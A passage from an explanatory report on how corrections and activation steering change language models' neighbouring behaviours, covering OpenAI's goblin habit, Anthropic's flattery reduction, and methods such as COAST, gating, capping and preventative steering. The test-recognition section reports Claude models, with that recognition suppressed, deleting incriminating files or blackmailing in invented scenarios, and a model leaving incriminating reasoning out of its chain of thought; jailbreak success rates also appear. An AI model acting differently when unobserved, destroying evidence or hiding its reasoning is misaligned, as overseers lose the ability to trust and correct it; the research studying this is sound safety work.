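If an attack recovers the knowledge, that is strong evidence that the knowledge survived, but a failed attack is weaker evidence of removal because a different attack might succeed. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) suspect that many methods leave knowledge recoverable partly because they overlook the embedding layer, which turns each token into the list of numbers that the first layer receives.

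## What deployed systems show

Companies correct unwanted behaviour in widely used models, but they seldom publish controlled comparisons like those researchers run on small open models. OpenAI described in unusual detail how the goblin habit spread and how the company responded, but wrote much less about what else the corrections changed.

### How the goblins spread

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the team to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

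A bigger rise with GPT-5.4 prompted a second investigation. ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model, and one of these, "Nerdy", came with instructions to be playful. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

The playful instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI also examined outputs from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good replies. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" above outputs to the same problem without those words.

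OpenAI gave this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions without those instructions rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with them. Raising the word's logit by the same amount everywhere would produce this pattern, because it multiplies a rare word's probability by about the same factor whether the word started at 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

The habit could then reinforce itself, because developers often reuse a model's own replies as examples for later training. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used to train GPT-5.5, as well as mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

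### Four corrections

OpenAI made four changes, which it lists in this order:

1. It retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026.
2. It removed the reward that favoured creature words.
3. It filtered out training data containing creature words.
4. It told GPT-5.5 not to mention such creatures when working in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The fourth was a stopgap, because GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, published the wording, which bans the six creatures above and all other animals and creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The instructions for earlier models in the same file contain no such ban, according to a report on Slashdot.

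Two of the four corrections, retiring the personality and adding the ban, changed the model's instructions, while the other two changed what later models learned. None used activation steering, so the case can't show whether subtracting a "goblin" vector would have been more or less precise.

OpenAI's account also reports no measurement of side effects. Its only clear result for a correction is that mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking after the Nerdy personality disappeared. That personality had produced two-thirds of all mentions, so removing it would have caused a large drop even if the model's behaviour elsewhere stayed the same. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4.

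OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a count of creature words for GPT-5.6 or the GPT-6 models, so it is unclear how well removing the reward and filtering the data worked, even at reducing mentions of goblins.

### What OpenAI could have measured

The most obvious neighbouring behaviour is legitimate talk about animals and mythical creatures. Suppose a correction lowered the logit for "goblin" everywhere, enough to make stray mentions ten times rarer. In a fairy tale where "goblin" had a 50% chance of being the next word, that chance would fall to about 9%. OpenAI could have checked for this side effect by asking the model for folk tales, advice on pigeons in the attic or facts about raccoons before and after each correction.

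A list of words is a poor boundary for the habit, because whether a mention is legitimate depends on how the model uses the word. OpenAI also looked at "frog", but concluded that most mentions were legitimate and left the word off its list of tics. A filter that deletes every text containing "pigeon" would remove a legitimate reply about pigeon diseases but keep an example of the habit, such as a reply that calls a software bug a "little frog". The Codex ban avoids this problem in principle because it has an exception for relevance, but it also covers "other animals", which includes the frogs that OpenAI had left off its list.

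The habit also extended beyond the named words. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) includes "Tragic little digital swamp creature" among the phrases that users reported. A filter for the six named creatures would miss it. Since suppressing one output makes others more likely, the model could also have moved to new metaphors, such as demons or haunted houses. Someone counting only goblins would mistake this for success. A better measure would be the share of replies with any unnecessary whimsical metaphor.

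Removing the reward could also have made ordinary replies less playful. The reward was meant to encourage a playful style, and its effect on mentions of goblins spread to replies outside the Nerdy personality. Other playful habits may have spread the same way. Some users would probably prefer drier replies, but OpenAI would need to measure the change to know how much playfulness it had given up.

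### An outside test of the Codex instructions

OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the lines that mention goblins. The company presented it as a way to "let the creatures run free", but it also lets anyone give GPT-5.5 the same tasks with and without the ban and look for other differences.

*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* (2026) describes a less precise test, which compared the whole Codex prompt with no standing instructions. The author asked five models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, several short questions ten times each. When asked for a favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times out of ten without the Codex prompt. It never chose "goblin" with the prompt, and gave answers such as "gumption" and "galleon" instead.

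The Codex prompt also changed the models' answers about goblins. Asked whether goblins were good or bad, GPT-5.5 answered "bad" all ten times without the prompt and "good" all ten times with it. GPT-5.4 went from two "good" answers to ten. These differences are too large to be chance, but any part of the prompt could have caused them. Repeating the question with only the goblin lines removed would show whether the ban caused them.

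The author had trouble reproducing the original habit. Without the Codex prompt, only two of 50 replies about fantasy and adventure mentioned goblins, and both came from older models. Small tests like this one easily miss rare habits. If a word appears in 1% of replies, there is about a 90% chance that ten replies won't include it. The operators of Arena, a site where people compare models, saw the rise in goblins in their own traffic, which is much larger than this test and had no instruction against mentioning goblins.

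### Less flattery and less warmth

Reducing sycophancy is harder than removing goblins, because flattery resembles a warmth that many users like. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), which covers the company's pre-release tests, reports that the model was less emotive and less positive than other recent Claude models in automated tests. Anthropic had meant to reduce some emotional expressions that could be part of harmful sycophancy, but it acknowledges that some of the reduction was accidental.

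Anthropic searched 250,000 conversations from early testing for signs of emotion. The model expressed happiness in 0.37% of them, about half the rate of other recent Claude models, and distress in 0.48%, about the same as before. The change therefore seems to have been limited to positive expressions, as one would expect if it came from training against flattery. Anthropic doesn't believe that safety generally requires a less expressive model.

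Another experiment exaggerated the changes that training had made. For each next token, the researchers took the logits from the new model and from an earlier version, and moved the new ones further in the direction they had already changed:

z = z_new + α(z_new − z_old)

At α = 0 the formula gives the new model, and at α = 1 it doubles the change from the earlier version. The exaggerated model was noticeably blunter. When a user got a fact wrong, it sometimes began its reply with "Let me offer a reality check". Anthropic thinks this probably comes from reducing sycophancy and warns that taking such reductions too far could make a model rude. But the formula exaggerates everything that changed between the two versions, so it can't isolate the effect of the sycophancy training.

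Users may object to too much warmth as well as too little. OpenAI found the goblins after users complained that a model seemed overfamiliar. A fall in warmth is a side effect whether or not users welcome it, and measuring it is a separate task from deciding how warm a model should be.

### Suppressing the recognition of tests

Anthropic has also steered the activations of its own commercial models, in experiments that include the controls missing from the goblin case. To find out whether Claude behaves well partly because it recognises when somebody is testing it, the researchers suppressed vectors related to this recognition and measured how often the model misbehaved.

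Researchers used 14 steering vectors for Sonnet 4.5. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one describing a scenario as fictional and another describing it as real. The main test put the model in 100 invented situations where it could benefit from misconduct, such as by deleting evidence against itself. Without steering, more than 80% of its responses mentioned that the situation might be a test, and it never misbehaved.

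Suppressing any of the 14 vectors made such remarks less common. Suppressing some of them also led the model to misbehave, in at most 8–9% of the situations. Suppressing ten random autoencoder features reduced the remarks less and caused no misbehaviour. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the same situations without steering.

Anthropic ran similar experiments on Claude Opus 4.5 with somewhat different vectors and tests. It set the steering strength to a quarter of the average activation's length, roughly the maximum before the model began producing strange text.

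| Model and test | Suppressing recognition of tests | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, 100 chances for misconduct | Misbehaviour rose from 0% to as much as 8–9% | Misbehaviour stayed at 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, automated audits | At least two vectors increased several kinds of concerning behaviour | Clearly smaller effects than the strongest vectors |
| Opus 4.5, automated audits | Misbehaviour usually rose modestly | Misbehaviour also rose, but less |
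| Opus 4.5, blackmail scenario | Misbehaviour rose slightly with some vectors | No rise |
| Opus 4.5, deceiving users and sycophancy | Several vectors made behaviour worse, and some made it better | Changes were sometimes just as large |

Random features sometimes changed the scores just as much, so the rise in sycophancy in Opus 4.5 could come from steering in any direction. The result for Sonnet 4.5's 100 situations is stronger, but its control is incomplete. Anthropic gave the random features the same length as the other autoencoder features, but the four vectors from prompt pairs had different lengths and so have no random vector of equal strength to be compared with.

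The side effects also depended on the situation. In a test about financial crimes, Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, with or without steering. Steering did not change Opus 4.5's behaviour in two of its three tests of serious misconduct, nor did it significantly change the model's scores on practical biology questions.

Even when measured with good controls, a rise in misbehaviour has two possible explanations. The model may have been behaving well because it suspected a test, so suppressing the suspicion reveals how it would act when it believed the situation was real. Or steering may have damaged the reasoning it uses to avoid misconduct. In one example, Sonnet 4.5 deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should, and Anthropic considers both kinds of explanation plausible. Either would be an unwelcome side effect for a developer who only wanted the model to stop remarking on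 tests.

Anthropic had removed the training scenarios that it suspected of teaching Claude to recognise tests, but Opus 4.5 still remarked on tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5 did. Anthropic suspects that these remarks were a side effect of another part of the training, which taught the model to think about why a user might be asking for something, since one possible reason is that the user is running a test.

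Later system cards report similar effects. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's recognition of tests modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour. According to *Section 4b*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, steering that model with vectors for peaceful or relaxed states made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Vectors for frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. Steering an agent to sound calmer might therefore also make it more reckless.

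### Comparing one model with the next

A company can detect a change in a related behaviour by comparing a new model with the previous one, and it can use its user traffic to measure how common the change is. It usually can't tell which correction caused the change, because successive models differ in many ways at once.

In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reported both how safely the model handled harmful requests and how helpful it was with legitimate ones. Astra offered a better combination of the two than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, so its greater safety did not come simply from refusing more requests of every kind. But Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Safety training may have taught the model to leave such information out, or a more capable model may have better control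 over what it writes. Comparing two finished models can't show which explanation is correct.

To isolate the effect of removing the goblin reward, OpenAI would have to train two copies of a model that differ only in that reward, which is expensive for a large model. Testing the Codex ban would be much cheaper, because OpenAI could leave it out of a random sample of sessions and compare how often the model mentions animals, makes jokes and finishes its tasks with and without the ban.

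## Methods meant to avoid side effects, and how they fared

Steering with few side effects would help companies that can't afford to train control copies of a large model. Researchers have proposed several methods meant to achieve this, and their results help show whether side effects are avoidable. Methods that rely only on the angles between vectors have done poorly. Making personality vectors perpendicular left most of their side effects in place, and partial orthogonalisation preserved refusal of plainly worded harmful requests but not of jailbreaks. Other methods search for the least damaging push, steer only part of the text, or apply the vector during training and remove it afterwards.

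### Finding the least damaging push

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, begin with a definition of the damage. Let *h* be an activation before steering, *x* the same activation afterwards and *f* the direction of some feature other than the steered one. Steering changes the reading along *f* by f·(x − h). Collateral damage is the average square of this change over all such features:

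damage = E[(f·(x − h))²] = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

E is the average, and the matrix Σ describes how the features' directions are spread out. Squaring counts increases and decreases equally and gives extra weight to large changes.

Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so the team can't calculate this average directly. They considered using sparse autoencoder features, but this would require a good autoencoder for every steered layer and would ignore the tendency of some features to occur together. Instead, they use the second moment of the model's own activations on a sample of reference text:

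Σ = E[h hᵀ]

For any direction of length 1, this matrix gives the average squared reading along it. Pushing activations along a direction with large readings in ordinary text therefore carries a larger penalty than pushing them equally far along one with small readings.

The team's method, COAST, looks for the cheapest way to reach a chosen amount of steering. It treats every activation as having length 1 and restores the original length afterwards. If *d* is the steered direction and *k* is the cosine the developer wants between it and the new activation, the problem is to

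minimise (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h), subject to ‖x‖ = 1 and d·x = k

COAST picks the activation with the least collateral damage from all those with the right length and the right amount of the steered behaviour. It starts from a simple solution and improves it in small steps that keep both conditions satisfied.

The simple solution, known as Slerp, is to rotate the activation straight towards *d*. Suppose an activation has a reading of 0 along *d* and readings of 0.6 and 0.8 along two other directions, and the developer wants a reading of 0.5 along *d*. Slerp shrinks the other two readings in proportion, to 0.52 and 0.69. If the second moment is nine times as large along the first of these two directions as along the second, the best solution keeps the first reading at 0.58 and reduces the other to 0.64. This reduces the weighted damage along the two directions by about 60% compared with Slerp.

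Nguyen and colleagues prove that Slerp is the best choice if the other features are spread evenly in all directions. It is also best if the developer wants to limit the worst possible change to any feature roughly perpendicular to *d*. COAST can therefore improve on Slerp only to the extent that some directions matter more than others.

In the experiments, the improvement was small. The team steered four models with 3 to 14 billion weights to comply with harmful requests, and measured general ability with six tests of 100 questions each. At the same attack success rate, COAST was up to 20% more accurate than ordinary vector addition. Compared with Slerp, however, it made little difference. These are averages over the full range of steering strengths:

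| Model | Attack success, Slerp | Attack success, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |

Slerp doesn't use the second moment at all, so the weighting can explain little of COAST's advantage over vector addition. Most of the advantage probably comes from preserving each activation's length and steering it to a chosen angle, as both methods do, instead of adding the same push everywhere. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Slerp sometimes outperformed COAST because COAST's search took steps that were too large. COAST slowed text generation by only 0.9% to 4.0%.

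The team also tested whether their measure of damage predicts lost ability. In Qwen2.5-14B, its correlation with accuracy was stronger than −0.9 on all six tests. But the data points came from two methods applied at a range of strengths, and stronger steering usually both increases the damage and lowers accuracy. A cruder measure, such as the length of the steering vector, might have correlated almost as well. Comparing different vectors at the same strength would show whether the measure's weighting improves its predictions.

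Collateral damage measures how activations line up with directions, so even a perfect correlation with test scores would not show what happens to a particular behaviour. The weighting may also miss important but rare behaviours. If the reference text contains few disguised harmful requests, the directions a model uses to recognise them may contribute little to Σ, and COAST would penalise changes along them only slightly. The framework lets developers give extra weight to features they want to protect, but they have to know which features those are.

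COAST's results also look better because of the behaviour it targeted. Its main experiments removed refusal, and removing refusal had few side effects in Siu and colleagues' benchmark too. Reducing hallucination would be a harder test.

### Steering only the tokens that need it

COAST steers every token, including those that show no sign of the unwanted behaviour. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2026), Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues add a gate to each steered layer. The gate, *g*, is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the token's activation:

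g = σ(θ·h + b)

h′ = (1 − g)h + g·T(h)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, θ and *b* are learned, and T is any steering method. With an ordinary steering vector, the second equation becomes h′ = h + gαv, so the gate multiplies the steering coefficient. At a coefficient of 2, the method adds 0.1 times the vector to a token with a gate of 0.05. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, the gate takes about 8,000 arithmetic operations, far fewer than the rest of the layer.

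DSAS learns its gates from a source set of unwanted text and a control set of text that steering should not change. To reduce toxicity, the team used 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. They averaged the activations over each sentence because nobody had labelled which words made it toxic.

The team added the gate to several steering methods and tested them on three small models. For each method, they reported the lowest toxicity it could reach without lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3% or making ordinary Wikipedia text more than 5% harder for the model to predict. The table shows the percentage of toxic replies with contrastive activation addition, the averaging method from Panickssery and colleagues:

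| Model | Unsteered | Steered at every token | Steered with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% |

MMLU accuracy was nearly the same with and without the gate, about a point below that of the unsteered model. At these settings, the gate allowed more suppression with the same side effects. A developer could instead use the gate to keep the original level of suppression with fewer side effects. CAST, an earlier method that switches steering either on or off, came close to this result in Qwen2.5-7B, reducing toxicity to 11.1% and leaving MMLU accuracy unchanged.

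The researchers also steered a model away from bananas, as a harmless stand-in for toxic content. Given the start of a fairy tale about an old man in a forest, the model steered at every token began writing about computer code, while the gated model wrote that the old man loved his many children. Given a sentence about a monkey eating bananas, the gated model avoided the fruit by writing that the monkey "lives in the file 1.txt". Gating preserved the unrelated story but not the quality of the text it was meant to change. The researchers had also doubled the steering strength for the gated model, which makes such nonsense more likely.

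Wikipedia articles and exam questions are easy to tell apart from toxic text. A news report that quotes an insult, or a victim's account of abuse, would be a harder test of the gate. A similar overlap between harmless and unwanted text probably explains why steering only selected prompts worked badly for bias in Siu and colleagues' benchmark. Jailbreaks make the activations of harmful requests look more like those of harmless ones, so a gate meant to strengthen refusal could stay nearly closed during an attack.

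Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on how well the gate separates the two sets. If the gate can't separate them at all, its output stays near 0.5 and the method steers every token at about half strength. A developer could double the coefficient to compensate, but the method would still steer every token equally.

### Training the model to tolerate the vector

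An earlier attempt changed the model instead of the vector. In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) reasoned that steering harms a model partly because its training did not include steered activations. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on ordinary requests while adding vectors to its activations, and penalised it for answering differently from the unsteered original. The penalty was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two models' next-token probabilities differ. The vectors represented concepts such as crime and anger, with randomly chosen strengths and signs. Some training steps used no vector, so that the model would also behave normally without steering. After training, the researchers applied their intended vector, which made the model more cautious about harmful requests.

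Stickland and colleagues trained a model to ignore a steering vector, but found that the vector still affected its replies to jailbreaks. They think this is because the training requests were all ordinary, so the model learned to ignore the vector only on familiar text. If they are right, steering could still cause the full side effects when a harmless request has an unusual format.

To measure side effects, the team used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades replies to open-ended questions out of 10:

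| Steering strength | Score of the original model | Score after tolerance training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.53 | 6.63 |
| Medium | 6.05 | 6.43 |
| Strong | 4.67 | 5.17 |

Tolerance training removed about four-fifths of the loss at medium strength but only about a quarter at the higher strength. Steering at the higher strength did more against one type of attack, in which the attacker writes the opening of a harmful answer for the model to continue. The success rate of this attack fell from 92% in the original model and 90% in the trained one to 74% in both. The success rate of ordinary jailbreaks fell only from about 20% to 17.6% in both.

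According to the paper's summary, its best method prevents 44% of jailbreaks. But in the main results, the best version that also kept a high MT-Bench score reduced the jailbreak success rate by about a third, from 20.3% to 13.5%. That version includes direct preference optimisation on harmful requests, which alone reduced the rate to 14.3%, so steering and tolerance training contributed little of the improvement.

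The team also tried steering only the requests that a classifier flagged as unsafe. Llama Guard 2, the harmful-content detector, classified every MT-Bench question as safe and flagged 70% of the prompts in the attack benchmark. With this filter, the original model achieved about the same combination of safety and quality as the specially trained one, so a developer with a good classifier may not need tolerance training. Some of the 30% of attack prompts that the classifier missed were ambiguous, such as requests for fiction about a crime, but any real attacks it missed would not be steered.

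### Limits instead of pushes

Gates and filters rely on a separate judgement about whether to steer. Activation capping uses the reading along the steered direction itself and changes an activation only if that reading passes a limit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) defines two versions. For a direction *v* of length 1 and a limit τ, they are

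cap: h′ = h − max(0, h·v − τ)v

floor: h′ = h + max(0, τ − h·v)v

In the flattery example from the first section, a cap at 5 would lower flattering replies from 8 to 5 and leave ordinary ones at 5, whereas subtraction lowered ordinary replies to 2. A lower cap would suppress flattery more but also change more ordinary text.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a floor to keep a model in its usual character. They had three open models play 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost. They subtracted the average activation across these roles from the average when the model answered as itself. The resulting direction, the assistant axis, measures how close the model is to its default character.

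Models left this default during some conversations even when nobody was attacking them. They mostly stayed close to it during coding and ordinary writing tasks, but discussions of personal distress or AI consciousness moved them away. In one simulated conversation, Qwen3-32B gradually began to endorse a user's delusion about having discovered a new kind of mind. With the floor in place, the model responded more cautiously to the same messages.

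For a larger test, the team used 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character willing to help with something harmful. Without steering, these prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, the floor reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. At least a quarter of the attacks would still succeed after a reduction of this size.

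The team measured no side effects, which is encouraging, particularly because they included the test of emotional intelligence to check for damage to soft skills. However, they chose the layers and the limit by comparing results on these same tests, so new tests might show slightly worse performance. They confirmed the chosen setting in only a few individual conversations.

The floor may affect more ordinary text than readers would expect from the phrase "normal range". Lu and colleagues set it at the 25th percentile of readings across 912,000 replies, many of them in character, and report that this is close to the average reading for the default assistant. If readings for individual tokens vary around that average, many tokens in ordinary replies must fall below the floor and receive a small push.

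The tests also don't cover playing harmless characters, the behaviour most likely to suffer. Requests for a particular literary voice were among those that moved models away from the default, so the floor would affect them too. The axis measures distance from the assistant, not harm. Qwen3-32B moved about equally far along the axis when it played an angel or a demon, but it gave harmful answers more often as the demon. Across roles, the correlation between position on the axis and the rate of harmful answers was only 0.39 to 0.52. A floor treats the angel and the demon alike, and a novelist might find that all the model's characters sound like an assistant. Danilov and colleagues saw something similar when they subtracted literary features from a smaller model.

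The normal range also depends on the language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, calculated a separate assistant axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. The other languages' axes had cosine similarities with the English axis ranging from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, compared with 0.97 between two separate calculations of the English axis. The model's average default activation was above the English floor in English and below it in all 30 other languages.

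A floor calibrated on English would therefore change ordinary replies in all of those languages, generally most in languages with little text online. Yoo and colleagues measured only where the activations lie and did not generate replies with the floor in place. They suggest calibrating the floor separately for each language. Otherwise, Swahili speakers might experience side effects that no English test could detect.

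### Adding a trait during training to keep it out of the weights

Preventative steering, unlike the other methods, requires no intervention while the model is in use. It comes from *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which introduced steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy, hallucination and evil. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes how researchers build these vectors from five pairs of contrasting instructions, in much the same way as the vectors in *Behavioral Couplings*.

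Subtracting a persona vector while the model writes carries the usual risks of steering, and removing a trait this way doesn't necessarily produce the opposite virtue. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) reports that subtracting the sycophancy vector increased how often a model challenged users when it should have only slightly, from 16% to 20%. A vector built from examples of constructive disagreement raised the rate to 39%, although unwarranted challenges also rose, from 1% to 5%.

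In preventative steering, the developer adds the vector of the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it when training ends. This can reduce the trait because the vector produces part of it during training, so the weights change less to match the training examples. For example, if the examples show hallucination at a level of 6 and the model starts at 1, ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until the model also reaches 6. If the developer adds a vector worth 4, the model already produces a level of 5, so the weights need to contribute only 1 more. Removing the vector afterwards leaves the model at 2 instead of 6.

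Real training is less tidy than this explanation, but a related method gives it some support. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) brings out the unwanted trait during training with an instruction instead of a vector. The instruction worked only if its meaning fitted the trait, and it reduced the pressure on the model to learn the trait in general. Inoculating a model against writing in Spanish also changed how strongly it learned to write in capital letters, a separate habit in the same training data. The researchers couldn't explain this side effect.

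By the same arithmetic, if the training data doesn't contain the unwanted trait, training with the vector should leave the model with less of the trait than it started with. If the examples and the model are both at level 1, adding a vector worth 4 makes the weights learn a change of −4 to compensate, and that change remains when the vector is removed. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, found this pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on accurate medical answers and on answers the model had written itself. Sycophancy and hallucination scores fell from their usual levels to about zero, while MMLU accuracy barely changed.

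Because of this compensation, preventative steering still has the problem of overlapping directions. If the vector for a trait also makes a model warmer, training with the vector added will adjust the weights to make the model colder, and the model will stay colder after the vector is removed. The final effect is in the same direction as subtracting the vector.

Preventative steering can still do less damage than subtraction. Chen and Arditi taught the same model 1,000 facts about events after its original training. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on these facts from about 6% to 93% but also made it hallucinate more. They then adjusted each type of steering until hallucination returned to its original level:

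| Method | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without steering | 93% |
| Vector added during fine-tuning | 79% |
| Vector subtracted while the model answers | 37% |

Both methods reduced hallucination to the same level, so their side effects can be compared fairly. The model lost about two-thirds of what it had learned under subtraction and about a sixth under preventative steering. The post calls the second loss minor, but it might matter to a company fine-tuning a model on its own documents. Unlike subtraction, preventative steering left MMLU accuracy intact, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the lost facts.

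### An audit of preventative steering

MMLU also doesn't measure whether a model still refuses harmful requests. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, using Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models. They fine-tuned each model on data that taught it either to hallucinate or to be sycophantic, and added the matching persona vector at 13 strengths from 0 to 3. They measured compliance with harmful requests on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and the unsafe prompts from XSTest.

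Steering did no apparent harm on the usual measures, with MMLU accuracy varying by at most 2.1 percentage points across steering strengths for any model and trait, and replies staying coherent, but refusal changed much more. Arrows in the table show the change from no steering to full strength. Fine-tuning without steering produced trait scores of 89% to 100%.

| Model | Trait | Trait score at full strength | Attack success on HarmBench |
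|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% → 48% |

The hallucination vector reduced attack success by 39 to 85 points, far more than it reduced hallucination. Most of this drop had already occurred at a strength of 1.25, which barely reduced hallucination (scores were still above 96%). In Llama, attack success fell to 14.5%, then rose again to 22.0% at high strengths.

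One possible explanation is that inventing an answer and complying with a harmful request both involve answering when the model should decline. The hallucination vector might then contain a general readiness to answer. If so, the weights wouldn't have to learn that readiness from the data when the vector is added during training.

The fine-tuning data partly supports this explanation but also makes the result harder to interpret. Without steering, the models trained to hallucinate had attack success rates of 61% to 91%, compared with 8% to 48% for those trained to be sycophantic. The hallucination data apparently weakened refusal on its own, so Tang and colleagues suggest that much of the steering's effect on safety may have been to counteract this damage.

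They didn't run the safety benchmarks on the original models, so it is unclear whether steering restored normal refusal or made the models more reluctant to answer than the originals, which could mean more over-refusal. XSTest was designed to detect exaggerated refusal, but the team reported results only for its unsafe prompts, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly on all three benchmarks.

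Sycophancy steering had smaller effects, and whether it appeared to improve or reduce safety depended on the benchmark. In Qwen2.5-14B, attack success on HarmBench showed no net change, the StrongREJECT score fell from 67% to 61%, and compliance with XSTest's unsafe prompts rose from 42% to 59%. In Llama, safety declined slightly on HarmBench and improved slightly on XSTest.

Some of these smaller differences may be noise, because each result comes from a single training run and the paper gives no confidence intervals. A change from 8.2% to 11.9% might not appear in a second run. The large reductions with the hallucination vector appeared in all three models and are much harder to attribute to chance. However, the study has no random-vector control, so it is unclear how much of the effect depends on which direction was added during training.

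The audit also can't show whether preventative steering is safer than subtraction, because the team applied subtraction to the original models, whose trait scores ranged from 4% to 34%, and didn't measure its effect on refusal. They also steered only one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered all of them. This may be why hallucination fell so little in the audit and returned to its original level in the earlier experiment.

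### What each method protects

All of these methods except preventative steering protect something that the developer defines in advance, and most studies tested little beyond it:

| Method | What it protects | Best evidence that it helps | What the experiments left untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| COAST | Directions with large readings in reference text | More accurate than vector addition at equal attack success, but nearly tied with Slerp | Behaviours other than refusal and general ability |
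| DSAS | Text that resembles the control set | Less toxicity within the same limits on lost ability | Harmless text that resembles toxic text |
| Tolerance training | Replies to ordinary requests | Most of the loss in quality disappeared at medium strength | Harmless requests in unusual formats |
| Capping with a floor | Activations already above the limit | Nearly 60% fewer harmful replies, with no loss on four tests | Fiction, harmless role-play and replies in other languages |
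| Preventative steering | Nothing in particular, although no vector is present during use | Far fewer lost facts than subtraction at equal hallucination | Over-refusal, warmth and most other behaviours |

The evidence that developers can reduce side effects is fairly strong. Several of these methods had smaller side effects than ordinary steering when the intended effect was equally strong, so weaker steering does not explain the difference. But Ong and colleagues found many small changes by scoring a wide range of everyday behaviours. None of these studies did that, so they could have missed similar changes.

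Combining methods might reduce side effects further. The gate in DSAS works with any steering operation, so a developer could use it to apply a cap only to text that resembles the unwanted behaviour. The combination would still have the weaknesses of both methods. For example, if the control sentences were all in English, the gate might open on harmless text in Swahili, where a cap calibrated on English could also be in the wrong place.

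## How to check for collateral changes

The researchers behind the methods in the last section left most everyday behaviours untested, so a developer who uses one has to run the missing tests. The procedure below applies to any intervention, although some steps need access to the model's activations:

1. List the neighbouring behaviours, and write down how large a change in each would matter.
2. Measure them in the unsteered model, twice.
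3. Measure them again at several steering strengths.
4. Repeat the test with random directions, and with an instruction that asks for the same change.
5. Score written replies as well as multiple-choice answers.
6. Correct for the number of tests, and use an equivalence test before claiming that a behaviour stayed the same.
7. Look inside the model for changes that the list missed.

The first step has to come before any results. A developer who chooses the tests afterwards can usually find some that look fine.

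### Choosing the behaviours

The list of behaviours to check should include behaviours that are close in meaning to the suppressed one, behaviours that are close to it in activation space, and behaviours that are common in the same situations. A developer steering against flattery might include praise for good work, the behaviours whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the flattery vector, and disagreement with a user's opinion.

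The cosine between steering vectors can justify adding a behaviour to the list to check, but it shouldn't be used to remove one. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four models with 7 to 8 billion weights on seven behaviours and measured how each vector changed the other six. Over 1,176 measurements, the cosine between two vectors had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the change in behaviour. When Raj ignored the signs, the correlation was only 0.04, so the size of the cosine barely predicted the size of the side effect. The forecasting method from Ong and colleagues can suggest more behaviours to add.

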